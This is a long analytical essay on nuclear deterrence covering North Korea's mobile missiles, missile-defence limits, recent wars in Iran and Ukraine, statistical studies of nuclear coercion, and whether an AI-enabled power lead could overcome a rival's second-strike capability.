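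Lieber and Press write that during some periods the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Soviet commanders often didn't know how exposed they were. A state with missile silos can at least count its enemy's accurate warheads, but its submarines can lose their concealment without any outward sign.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union built submarines whose longer-range missiles let them stay in defended waters near home, known as bastions. Those waters were too shallow for sound to carry over long distances, so the Americans responded with ships towing sensitive microphones and, reportedly, with taps on Soviet undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he was comfortable that the navy could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice.

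Analysts who called submarines invulnerable were therefore wrong about that period. But the United States may still have been unable to disarm the Soviet Union, which also had many missiles in hardened silos and could launch them within minutes in a crisis. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked. The navy also had unusual advantages, including noisy targets, narrow passages and many years of practice.

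### Finding North Korea's launchers

Submarines matter little in North Korea's case for now, since it has no operational submarine-launched missiles. Its long-range missiles travel on trucks. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) reports that North Korea paraded eight launchers for intercontinental missiles in 2020 and twelve for the Hwasong-17 alone in 2023. The 30 launchers assumed in the arithmetic are therefore a plausible round number for the near future, but nobody outside North Korea knows the true figure.

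People who doubt that an air force could find such launchers often cite the 1991 Gulf War, when American aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a single confirmed kill. Long and Green think that campaign is a bad guide. The Americans had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand, and pilots took few risks to stop missiles with conventional warheads. A Scud also weighs less than half as much as a large mobile intercontinental missile, so it can be hidden in more places. And the Americans were not going to use nuclear weapons, which could have destroyed launchers whose locations were known only roughly.

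Long and Green's remaining reason is weaker for North Korea. Iraqi crews used landlines and couriers, which gave American eavesdroppers little to intercept. Long and Green doubted that a nuclear power would do the same, because crews cut off from headquarters would need authority to fire on their own. Seven years after they published, North Korea passed its law on automatic retaliation, so Kim may be willing to risk giving crews that authority in exchange for launchers that send fewer signals the Americans could intercept.

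Late in the Cold War, the United States aimed to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the Soviet Union's mobile missiles, according to an official history of the National Security Agency quoted by Long and Green. At 75%, seven or eight of 30 launchers would survive. Mobile missiles are hard to destroy partly because they can move before a strike arrives. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away half an hour after a satellite spots it. If it could go in any direction, the attacker would have to cover more than 1,200 square kilometres. But North Korea's mountains and poor roads narrow the search considerably, and a stealthy drone that stays overhead can follow the truck.

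The mountains also help the defender. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that North Korean missile bases mostly lie in narrow, dead-end valleys, with underground shelters for the launchers. Delaney reported in 2018 that CSIS researchers had identified at least 13 undeclared bases. *North Korea's Tunnel Network Is Impressive (But Not Invulnerable)*, in The National Interest, explains that satellites can find many such sites because digging leaves piles of rubble and heavy launchers need suitable roads. A valley with one exit is also easy to watch and perhaps to block. But Bandow (2018), in *Avoiding a Korean Calamity*, judged that the United States probably didn't know where all of North Korea's nuclear facilities were, and that many might be too deep to reach.

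Solid-fuel missiles have since made a disarming strike harder. Crews have to fuel a liquid-propellant missile before launch, which takes time and gives satellites a chance to detect the preparations. North Korea first tested the solid-fuel Hwasong-18 in 2023, and a crew can drive it out of a tunnel and fire it much sooner than a liquid-propellant missile.

The United States would have its best chance of destroying North Korea's missile launchers when there was no crisis and most of them were parked in known tunnels, but a president would then have little reason to start a nuclear war. In a crisis he might have a reason, but Kim would probably have scattered the launchers by then, and an American build-up of troops and aircraft would have given him days of warning. Destroying the intercontinental missiles would also leave the much more numerous short-range ones. Some of these can carry either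 nuclear or conventional warheads, so the allies would have to attack them all to protect Seoul and Tokyo.

### Shooting down what is left

The continental United States has one system for stopping intercontinental missiles, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense. Its 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California, are designed to hit a warhead as it coasts through space. In 20 tests since 1999, they hit the target 11 times. According to the American Physical Society study, the military scripted these tests to succeed. Only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and as of 2021 none had included complex countermeasures.

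Since one interceptor is unreliable, the operators would fire four or five at each target. If each has a 55% chance of hitting and misses are independent, at least one of four will hit 96% of the time. But if the interceptors share a design flaw, or all home in on the wrong object, extra shots don't help. If there is an even chance that decoys divert the whole salvo, the chance of a hit falls from 96% to 48%. The 80% interception rate used in the earlier arithmetic could be too low for a bare warhead and much too high for a well-disguised one.

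Decoys work in space because there is no air to slow light objects, so a balloon travels on the same path as a warhead. An attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon. A single missile with one warhead and ten convincing decoys would present 11 targets, and firing four interceptors at each would use up all 44. North Korea hasn't shown that it can do this with a long-range missile, but according to the study, it will probably be able to. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could also blind the defender's radars.

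The physicists conclude that for the next 15 years the system can't be relied on against more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles. The Pentagon's testing office comes to a similar but more positive conclusion, that the system has shown it can defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. North Korea would want to attack with more missiles and better decoys than either assessment assumes, but after an American first strike it might have only one or two missiles left.

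Press is more hopeful about defences. He writes that new naval radars are 35 times as sensitive as the old ones, so a few ships could protect an area the size of the United States and "mop up" any missiles that survived a first strike. In November 2020 a ship destroyed a target missile of intercontinental range, in very favourable conditions. But even with more sensitive radar, the defender must still distinguish warheads from decoy balloons, and Press mentions only possible progress on that.

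Another option is to hit the missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases any decoys. For North Korean missiles, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* puts the time available at about 100 to 200 seconds, in which an interceptor would have to travel more than 500 kilometres. Interceptors in orbit could be closer, but each one circles the Earth and is out of range most of the time. According to the American Physical Society study, stopping one Hwasong-18 would take at least 1,600 orbiting interceptors, and stopping ten launched together would take about 16,000.

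In January 2025, President Trump ordered a missile defense system, now called Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) put the cost of a system broadly matching his order at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The government had budgeted $185 billion, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and interceptors in space accounted for more than half of the budget office's estimate. The two figures describe different systems, because the administration had released so few details that the budget office had to invent a design, with four layers and several thousand satellites. The office found that Russia or China could still overwhelm the system, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

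Golden Dome's aim may now be narrower. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes its purpose as stopping attacks on the national leadership and attacks by "rogue" actors, a much smaller task than stopping a full Russian strike. Lamb and Grego (2026), who also led the American Physical Society study, reject the project on technical and financial grounds in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. The Pentagon is going ahead, and by August 2026 it had committed 90% of the current funding, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026).

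By the physicists' ratio, 5,000 interceptors in orbit would be enough to defend against about three Hwasong-18 missiles launched together. That defence would be little use against an intact arsenal but could be valuable against the few missiles that survived a first strike. A rival therefore has reason to worry about a defence that its full arsenal could easily defeat. The physicists think this worry is one reason China may be building hundreds of new silos.

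### Whether losing two cities differs from losing twenty

Strategists disagree about how much the United States would gain from being able to destroy most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear arsenal. One side, which included Bundy, holds that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter, so the ability to destroy the rest brings little benefit and adds danger. This view extends the Cold War idea of assured destruction to much smaller arsenals. The other side favours damage limitation. It argues that if a nuclear war happens anyway, losing two cities instead of twenty would save millions of people, and that it would be strange for a government not to prepare for that.

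The two views lead to different decisions in the case of the 30 launchers. Suppose there is no missile defence, each surviving missile destroys a city, and a president thinks the rival may be about to fire them all. If he strikes first with 95% effectiveness, he expects to lose 1.5 cities. If he waits, he expects to lose 30 multiplied by the chance of an attack. To minimise expected losses, he should strike once he puts that chance above 5%. But striking carries a 79% chance of losing at least one city. If he most wants to lose none, he should wait unless he is at least 79% sure that the attack is coming.

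A 5% estimate can easily be wrong, and a false alarm in a crisis could push an estimate that high. If Kim believes that an American president might strike on a modest suspicion, he has more reason to fire first. The ability to limit damage can therefore make the attack it guards against more likely. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued in 2016 that the United States should give up trying to limit damage from China's arsenal, partly because of such pressures to fire first.

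Supporters answer that the ability to disarm a rival is useful even without a first strike. Lieber and Press think it could discourage a rival from starting a conventional war, or from using nuclear weapons while losing one, though they accept that it may also cause arms races. Press adds that almost every nuclear state has refused to rely on a small, vulnerable arsenal. China was the main exception, and it has been changing its mind. This is fair evidence that governments doubt whether a slight chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack, but weaker evidence that a rival would attack them, since a cautious government will want a wide margin of safety.

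The argument matters more when the rival's arsenal is small. If 1% of missiles get through, a rival that fires 3,000 destroys about 30 cities, and the attacker's country is ruined whichever side is right. If the rival has only 30 launchers, the same 1% gives the attacker a 74% chance of losing no cities, a 22% chance of losing one and about a 4% chance of losing more. The chance of losing none could plausibly tempt a president. The temptation may not last, because the weaker state can add launchers, and with 60 the chance of losing no cities falls to 55%.

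South Korea would judge the risk of a first strike on North Korea differently than the United States would. A strike that destroyed every intercontinental missile but missed two short-range ones could spare every American city and still lead to the destruction of Seoul.

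## What other conflicts and statistical studies show

Kim Jong Un has artillery within range of Seoul and a treaty with China as well as nuclear weapons, so the Korean case alone cannot show how much the nuclear weapons matter. Other countries' experience helps to separate these explanations. Since 2003 the United States and its allies have attacked several hostile governments that had no nuclear weapons, including those of Iraq, Libya and Iran, but have avoided fighting Russia, which has thousands of them.

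| Target | Nuclear status | What outside powers did | What happened to the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | No weapons and no active programme | Invaded | Lost power within three weeks |
| Libya, 2011 | Gave up an early programme in 2003 | Bombed his forces for seven months | Rebels killed him |
| Iran, 2025 | Close to a bomb, but without one | Bombed for twelve days | Survived |
| Iran, 2026 | Close to a bomb, but without one | Bombed and blockaded | Killed on the first day, but his government survived |
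| Russia, since 2022 | About 4,000 warheads | Imposed sanctions and armed Ukraine | Still in power |

### Iraq and Libya

American troops entered Iraq on 20 March 2003 and took Baghdad on 9 April. The Bush administration had justified the war partly by the danger of an Iraqi nuclear bomb. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, warned that the "smoking gun" might be a mushroom cloud, according to The Cipher Brief. Inspectors later searched for Iraq's supposed weapons and found none.

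The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 even though American officials thought it had chemical and biological weapons. But they wanted to act before Iraq had a nuclear weapon, which suggests they expected an invasion to be much more dangerous once it did.

Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear programme in December 2003. When Libyans rose against him in 2011, NATO aircraft bombed his forces until rebels caught and killed him. In *If America Topples North Korea and Iran, What Happens Next?*, Perkovich (2017) writes that North Koreans say this would not have happened if Gaddafi had kept the programme, but adds that he had no significant nuclear capability to give up. Gaddafi's engineers had centrifuge parts and a bomb design but were years from a weapon, so he might not have had one by 2011 even if he had kept the programme.

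A Libyan nuclear bomb could well have deterred NATO from intervening, though it would not have stopped the rebels. NATO governments said they were intervening to protect Libyan civilians, and they would hardly have risked one of their own cities for that.

### Iran

Iran had stayed close to a bomb without building one. If this was meant to deter attack, it failed in June 2025, when Israel bombed Iran for twelve days and American aircraft also struck its nuclear sites. *The North Korean Way of Proliferation*, from the MIT Security Studies Program, describes the strategy as "in tatters" and argues that its failure vindicates North Korea, which progressed steadily towards a weapon with few delays.

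The second war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials. *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (Bennett, 2026) reports that the United States hit roughly 1,000 targets that day and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties. ChinaTalk's *Iran* puts the American total at 6,000 targets after two weeks.

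President Trump told Iranians that Khamenei's death was their best chance to seize the government. On 6 March he demanded unconditional surrender and an acceptable new leader. Pakistan Today's *Trump's Iran war goals only partly achieved* (2026) compares his aims with the results by mid-June:

| American aim | Result by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Destroy missiles and drones | After a month, a third destroyed and another third probably damaged, destroyed or buried; Iran was still firing in June |
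| Weaken conventional forces | 161 naval vessels and 82% of air defences destroyed, and the air force grounded |
| Prevent a nuclear weapon | Iran less than a year from a bomb, the same estimate as after the 2025 strikes |
| End support for armed groups abroad | The groups were weaker, but Iran would not abandon them |
| Replace the government | Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him |

The United States got most of what it could take by brute force, such as ships and radars, but much less of what required Iran's consent. In July, American intelligence agencies judged that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

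People disagree about who won. In the spring, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an "overwhelming victory on the battlefield" (NDTV, *US claims victory in Iran conflict despite ongoing ceasefire talks in Islamabad*). The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn’t Win the War* argues that Iran is losing the longer contest and that the task now is to keep it weaker than it was in 2023. But Suzanne Maloney, an Iran specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks Iran has "come out stronger than before" (Business Standard, *Six months of war*, 2026). Iran's armed forces are plainly weaker, so her judgement makes most sense if it refers to Iran's influence over its neighbours and shipping.

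The war has not ended either. The two governments signed a memorandum in June, but the ceasefire collapsed in July. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks, an American naval blockade and continuing strikes in late November.

### Why Iran's government survived without a bomb

Air strikes can kill a ruler, but someone on the ground has to take over the government. The military historian Bret Devereaux argued in *Miscellanea* (2026) that the United States had the resources to invade Iran, which is nearly four times the size of Iraq, but would never have had the political will, because Iran did not threaten the existence of the United States. Even stopping Iran's missile and drone attacks would have required a large ground force to seize a buffer zone inside the country, according to an analyst quoted by PBS.

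Iran could also hurt its enemies without defeating them. It used mines, drones and small boats to largely close the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The Korea Times' *How Trump's goals for Iran war shifted over six months* (2026) describes how the closure raised fuel and fertiliser prices and put pressure on American politicians. Although its navy was wrecked, Iran did serious economic damage to much richer states, a larger exception to Schelling's "price of admission" than the V-2 was. The damage was still far smaller than the destruction of a city, and it did not stop the bombing.

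As in Korea, such obstacles could make the losses from an invasion outweigh its gains even with no nuclear risk. But a bomb might have protected Iran from the air campaign that Trump did order. The United States and Israel killed Khamenei within hours of starting that campaign, and no state has killed the ruler of a nuclear-armed rival.

But North Korea's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons is only one of three reasons the Toda Peace Institute gives for why Trump attacked Iran in 2026 and did not attack North Korea in his first term. The other two are that he was more cautious about using force then, and that South Korea did not want war, whereas Israel was eager to fight Iran.

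### What the Iran war suggests about Korea

The defence analyst Bruce Bennett thinks the war in Iran weakens the American threat to end Kim's regime if he uses a nuclear weapon. The threat deters Kim only if he believes the United States is willing and able to carry it out. In Iran, the attackers had unprecedented intelligence on where the leaders were and killed many of them, yet the structure of government survived. Bennett says intelligence on North Korea's leaders will almost certainly never be as good. He adds that North Korea's 2022 law on automatic launch makes any attempt to kill them more dangerous. He concludes that Washington should reconsider the threat.

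That is a good argument against relying on air strikes to remove a government. It is weaker as a prediction of what would follow a North Korean nuclear attack, because the United States would then be much more willing to use its own nuclear weapons or support a South Korean invasion. Kim may also care less than Bennett implies about whether his government would outlive him, and Khamenei's death would not reassure him if he wants to stay alive.

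The war also offers evidence on whether an attacker could find and destroy mobile missiles. Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* notes that Iran's scattered launchers and buried depots kept the attackers from destroying everything. After a month, American sources could confirm the destruction of only a third of the missiles and drones. If an attack on 30 North Korean launchers did equally well, 10 to 20 would survive. But Iran's arsenal was far larger, and an attacker facing nuclear missiles would concentrate on them from the start and might use nuclear weapons itself.

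The institute thinks the war could lead North Korea to lower its threshold for using nuclear weapons. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that some analysts expect Iran to try harder to get a nuclear bomb, to gain the kind of protection North Korea has.

### Western restraint over Ukraine

When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, the United States led a coalition of several hundred thousand troops to drive it out. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO governments refused to send troops to fight or to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine against Russian aircraft. President Biden said that direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be a third world war.

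The political scientist Robert Kelly (2025) counts this restraint among the clearest recent demonstrations of the value of nuclear weapons. He writes that Russia's nuclear threats blunted Western help for Ukraine, and contrasts this with Israel's attack on non-nuclear Iran. The threats seem to have slowed the help more than they limited it. Western governments sent long-range rocket artillery in 2022 and tanks in 2023, and in late 2024 they let Ukraine fire some of their missiles into Russia. They had earlier considered each of these steps too risky. When Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, the next step became easier to take, although, as in Schelling's Russian roulette, surviving one step shows little about the danger of the next.

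Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) points out that Russia also held back, attacking Western weapons once they had crossed into Ukraine but not hitting NATO territory. The essay says that Putin evidently came close to using tactical nuclear weapons when his troops were retreating in 2022, and that his own generals, China and India helped dissuade him.

Nuclear weapons may not fully explain why NATO did not go to war with Russia over Ukraine. NATO had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine, and Russia's army was much stronger than Iraq's. A Russia without nuclear weapons might also have escaped a war with NATO, but its enemies would at least have had to consider one seriously.

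### When weaker states attack nuclear powers

On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian agents launched drones from trucks hidden near several Russian air bases. By Ukraine's count, they damaged 41 aircraft and destroyed at least ten nuclear-capable heavy bombers. Russia had said in 2024 that an attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. It responded with about 400 drones and 40 missiles, all conventional.

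Kritik Bakis concludes from this and other attacks that "nuclear deterrence is not working". Iran and its allies have repeatedly fired missiles at Israel, which most outsiders believe has nuclear weapons, and in March 2026 Iran aimed at Israel's reactor at Dimona. Ukraine went further in August 2024, when it invaded Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months.

The essay's conclusion is too broad. The drones left Russia's silos and missile submarines untouched, so Russia could still have destroyed Ukraine or the United States. In Kursk, Ukrainian troops held only a strip of borderland and were never going to take Moscow. These attacks show that a nuclear arsenal will not stop a desperate enemy from hitting back, but not that an enemy could safely overthrow the arsenal's owner. The essay accepts that nuclear deterrence still works between NATO and Russia.

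Older cases are similar. On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai and the Golan Heights, which Israel had occupied since 1967. Israel probably already had a small nuclear arsenal. But Egypt planned to seize a strip along the Suez Canal and then bargain, and most of the fighting took place outside Israel's own borders. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982 although Britain had submarines armed with nuclear missiles. The islands had about 1,800 inhabitants, and Britain recaptured them with conventional forces in ten weeks. A nuclear attack on Argentina would have done Britain more harm than losing the islands.

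In *Tempting Fate* (2019), the political scientist Paul Avey argues that non-nuclear states confront nuclear ones when they believe they can keep the fight below the level at which nuclear use would make sense. This argument risks being circular, because after any war without nuclear use, one can say the stakes must have been too low. Egypt is a fairly good case for Avey because its commanders set their limited objectives before the war. A clear counterexample would be a state that set out to occupy a nuclear power's capital and met no nuclear response, but that has never happened.

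### The American monopoly, Vietnam and Afghanistan

Between August 1945 and August 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, so no one could retaliate in kind. It still gained little from the Soviet Union. Stalin kept his troops in eastern Europe, installed communist governments there, blockaded West Berlin, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and had his scientists build a bomb.

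The American advantage was smaller than it looked. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. None of those 50 was assembled, and a team of 39 men needed two days to put one together. Soviet troops could have overrun much of western Europe in the meantime. Washington sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the Berlin blockade, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. An airlift broke the blockade by supplying the city for almost a year.

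The American nuclear monopoly may have helped to keep the Soviet army out of western Europe, though nobody knows whether Stalin wanted to attack. It did not give the United States control over territory that Soviet troops already occupied. American voters had also just been through a world war, and few wanted to fight another over who governed Poland.

The United States later lost to much weaker opponents that had no nuclear weapons. It fought in Vietnam for years, lost more than 58,000 troops and withdrew in 1973, and North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975. In Afghanistan, American and allied Afghan forces drove the Taliban from power within about two months in late 2001, but the Taliban retook the country in August 2021.

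North Vietnam had powerful backers, including two with nuclear weapons, and an American invasion of the North might have brought China into the war. The Taliban had refuge in Pakistan but no such protector. Their advantage was that they would keep fighting longer than Americans were willing to stay. Iraq's government fell in three weeks, but the United States then spent years fighting insurgents. Regime change therefore involves both removing a government and keeping it out, and nuclear deterrence mainly affects the first.

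### Studies of threats and crises

Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2013 article *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* examined 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. Nuclear-armed states got their way about 20% of the time, and other states about 32%. Nuclear states still did no better after a regression accounted for other differences between cases, such as the two sides' military strength and what was at stake.

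They give two reasons. A nuclear state that wants a piece of territory can often take it with conventional forces, so the nuclear threat adds little. Carrying out a nuclear threat over a modest demand would also hurt the state more than the demand was worth. The war with Iran fits this pattern. Inkstick's *Why Didn't US Nukes Force Iran to Capitulate* (2026) notes that America's arsenal did not make Tehran submit in either of two wars in about a year.

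Kroenig's 2013 article on nuclear superiority appeared in the same issue of *International Organization* and reached a more favourable result. He studied 20 crises between 1945 and 2001 in which both sides had nuclear weapons. These crises involved 26 pairs of opponents, and he counted each state in a pair separately, for a total of 52 observations. The state with more warheads achieved its basic goals 14 times out of 26 (54%), while the state with fewer did so 4 times (15%). The association remained when he allowed for conventional strength and other factors.

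The two articles measure success differently. Kroenig counts a state as successful if it achieves its goals in a crisis, which may only mean keeping what it already has. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only successful demands for change. Nuclear superiority could therefore help a state defend its position without helping it force concessions from a rival, as Schelling would have expected.

Kroenig's result also depends on a few judgements about who won. If no pair had two winners, the state with more warheads won 14 of the 18 decided contests. If superiority made no difference, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. If two of those victories had gone to the other side, the split would be 12 to 6, and one at least that uneven would occur about 24% of the time. Recoding two results is plausible, since historians still argue about who came out ahead over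 Berlin and Cuba. Several pairs also come from the same crisis, so the evidence is weaker than 26 separate contests would provide.

Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal's *Winning with the Bomb* (2009) found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail in crises against non-nuclear opponents, and that these crises were shorter. Their companion article, *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, is closer to the question of what a strong state can impose on a weaker nuclear one. It found that states used less violence against opponents that had nuclear weapons. Sukin and Fanlo's more recent study of 24 crises, in which much stronger states did badly, is consistent with this.

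### Studies of war between nuclear states

Robert Rauchhaus tested whether nuclear weapons prevent wars in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009). He recorded whether pairs of states had a dispute, used force or went to war in each year from 1885 to 2000. When both states had nuclear weapons, they were far less likely to fight a war but more likely to have smaller clashes, as the stability-instability paradox predicts. When only one state had them, the pair was more likely to fight at every level, including war.

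Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reanalysed this work in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). They noticed that Rauchhaus's estimates implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war than other pairs, a difference too large for caution to plausibly explain. The number arose because his data contained no wars between nuclear states. The best fit to zero wars is a probability of exactly zero, so a standard statistical model has no finite estimate in this case, and the software stops at some enormous figure.

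With more suitable methods, Bell and Miller found no statistically significant difference between nuclear pairs and other pairs in either war or smaller clashes. But wars are so rare, and nuclear pairs so few, that even a large effect could be hard to detect, so this finding does not show that nuclear weapons have no effect.

Bell and Miller found that pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict, but not more war. Nuclear states seemed to acquire wider interests and so to quarrel with more countries. Bell and Miller concluded that weak states were not using nuclear weapons as a shield while they provoked stronger non-nuclear ones. This is some evidence against the fear that any weak state with a bomb will become aggressive, although Pakistan's behaviour at Kargil fits that fear.

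### Counting overthrown governments

The rarity of war makes it even harder to measure the effect of nuclear weapons on regime change. In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Alexander Downes counts 120 leaders whom foreign powers removed between 1816 and 2011. None of them ruled a nuclear-armed state. This is the most direct evidence that nuclear deterrence limits what a stronger state can impose, but it is weaker than it first seems.

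There were roughly 15,000 country-years in that period, counting each country once for every year it existed, and foreign powers removed a leader in about 0.8% of them. Nuclear-armed states have had about 500 country-years up to 2026. At the same rate, they would have lost about four leaders this way, and the chance of losing none would be under 2%. But most of those years belong to the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, Britain, France and China, which would be hard to overthrow even without nuclear weapons. Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea account for about 145 of the country-years. At the same rate, they would have lost 1.2 leaders, and the chance of losing none would be about 31%.

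A record of zero among the weaker nuclear states could therefore easily be luck. The calculation also treats all countries and periods alike, although they differ. North Korea and Israel have had unusually determined enemies, so their survival is stronger evidence for deterrence than an average country's would be, but Israel's strong army and American help may also explain its survival.

Nuclear weapons have not stopped outsiders from secretly trying to overthrow the governments that have them. Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) identifies 64 covert and six open American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. About 39% of the covert attempts succeeded. The failures included support for partisans in Soviet republics such as Ukraine and Lithuania after Stalin had the bomb. The agents who parachuted in were too small a threat to Stalin's hold on power for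 him to start a nuclear war over them, and also too small to overthrow him.

### Which states get the bomb and which threats get made

Statistical comparisons are less convincing because governments seek nuclear weapons when they feel threatened, not at random. Perkovich argues that American threats made North Korea develop its weapons faster, and quotes the Indian general Krishnaswamy Sundarji, who concluded from the 1991 Gulf War that anyone who fights the United States had "better have nuclear weapons". A state with such enemies will have more crises than most, with or without a bomb. A simple comparison might therefore suggest that nuclear weapons cause conflict, even if the conflict came from the threats that led the state to seek them.

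The opposite bias, which makes nuclear weapons look more effective than they are, is also possible. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Nuclear Politics* (2017) that a weak state without a protector has difficulty getting the bomb, because a stronger enemy can attack before the weapon is ready. The states that succeed are disproportionately those that already had a strong army, a powerful ally or some other way to inflict heavy losses on an attacker, so they would have been hard to overthrow anyway. North Korea, with its artillery within range of Seoul, fits this description.

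In *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes* (2009), Erik Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo tried to adjust for the reasons states acquire nuclear weapons. They found that the weapons had little effect on how often states fought but seemed to increase their owners' diplomatic influence. Such an adjustment can cover only measurable reasons, so it misses motives such as a ruler's private fear of being overthrown.

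Studies of threats are also hard to interpret because governments usually avoid threats they expect to fail. Suppose a strong state considers 100 demands on non-nuclear rivals, of which 40 would work, and 100 on nuclear rivals, of which only 10 would. It can judge its chances fairly well, so it makes 60 of the first set and 15 of the second. If 36 and 9 succeed, the success rate is 60% against both kinds of rival. A researcher who sees only the threats would conclude that nuclear weapons made no difference, even though they had cut the number of demands the strong state could win from 40 to 10.

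Nuclear states may also gain concessions without making a threat, because a frightened neighbour gives way first. Lists of threats leave out these concessions, as well as the demands that a president drops in a private meeting. Declassified records can reveal some of these decisions, as they have for the American debates of 1994, but North Korea and most other nuclear states keep their records closed.

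## If AI multiplies a state's power but its rival can still retaliate

Past rivalries were often very unequal, but AI might make future ones far more so. Suppose one state uses AI to grow much faster than everyone else, build weapons in enormous numbers and break into most computer networks, while its rivals' nuclear forces can still survive an attack. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could take away the rivals' ability to retaliate. Even if it does not, the leading state might defeat a rival without ever giving that rival a good enough reason to fire.

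### The argument from North Korea

Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani, in their 80,000 Hours interview, expect nuclear weapons to limit what such a lead could win. Put together, their argument has four premises:

1. Wealth used to buy control over other states by paying for armies, but no army can safely conquer a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
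2. Such a state can also answer other kinds of pressure on its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war.
3. North Korea shows that both points hold even against vastly richer enemies.
4. AI would give the leading state more wealth, better weapons and more ways to hurt people at a distance, all of which the United States already has.

If these hold, even a huge AI lead would not let a state control a nuclear-armed rival on matters the rival considers vital. Fearon applies this to everything from today's AI to hypothetical superintelligence. He accepts that AI could bring massive economic growth but sees no way for a state to use that growth to seize a nuclear power's territory. New ways of harming another country's people from afar would only add to those that nuclear states already have.

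The threshold model supports much of this, because even if the stronger state could win a conventional war without losses, it would accept only slightly more nuclear risk. But North Korea's artillery and the difficulty of policing its cities after an invasion also help protect it. If AI-guided weapons could disable the artillery in minutes and robots could police the cities, North Korea would have to rely almost entirely on its nuclear weapons for deterrence.

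AI might also change how much a government fears retaliation. In a reply to a reader of the online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author suggests that leaders who no longer need their citizens' labour may take more risks with those citizens' lives. In the model, a state that feared nuclear damage only a tenth as much still could not outlast a ruler facing overthrow, but it could win many smaller disputes.

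North Korea has also had China's help, and a state that falls behind in AI might have no such patron. A rival that produced most of the world's output might be able to pay every potential patron not to help the weaker state.

The premise I would expect to fail first is the last one, that AI only adds to advantages the United States already has.

America's advantages over North Korea are largely more and better versions of things the North also has, such as missiles and hackers. But a state whose AI had done decades of research in a few years might have tools unlike any that other states have. Winter-Levy accepts that new technologies could "route around nuclear weapons", but he adds that states have had very mixed results using sanctions, hacking or propaganda to coerce nuclear powers.

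### Subnuclear dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for an AI lead that leaves a rival able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with this lead can win conflicts below the nuclear level, but it lacks what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly", which would leave no rival able to check it.

A state that dominates below the nuclear level could still gain a great deal. Fearon expects AI to help states take territory from non-nuclear opponents, much as Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. AI might also help them take marginal territory from nuclear-armed opponents. He worries, for example, that China could begin an attack on Taiwan by using better-aimed missiles to disable American forces in the western Pacific.

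Proxy wars are another opportunity. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that a state with a large AI lead could start them "with impunity", because nuclear powers do not usually threaten nuclear war over them. They think this could greatly increase the amount of war in the world without much increasing the risk of all-out nuclear war. "Impunity" is probably too strong, since every proxy war carries some risk of escalation, but the war in Ukraine suggests that the risk can stay low for years.

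A lead in AI research takes time to become a military advantage. Fearon points out that a state still has to build the factories, train the forces and settle thousands of small disputes about how to use a new weapon. He also guesses that better sensors and more accurate weapons will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. If both sides can break into each other's networks, neither can trust its own equipment, which might make both more reluctant to start a war. But a state that could clear its own networks of intrusions while disabling its rival's would have a large advantage, at least for a while.

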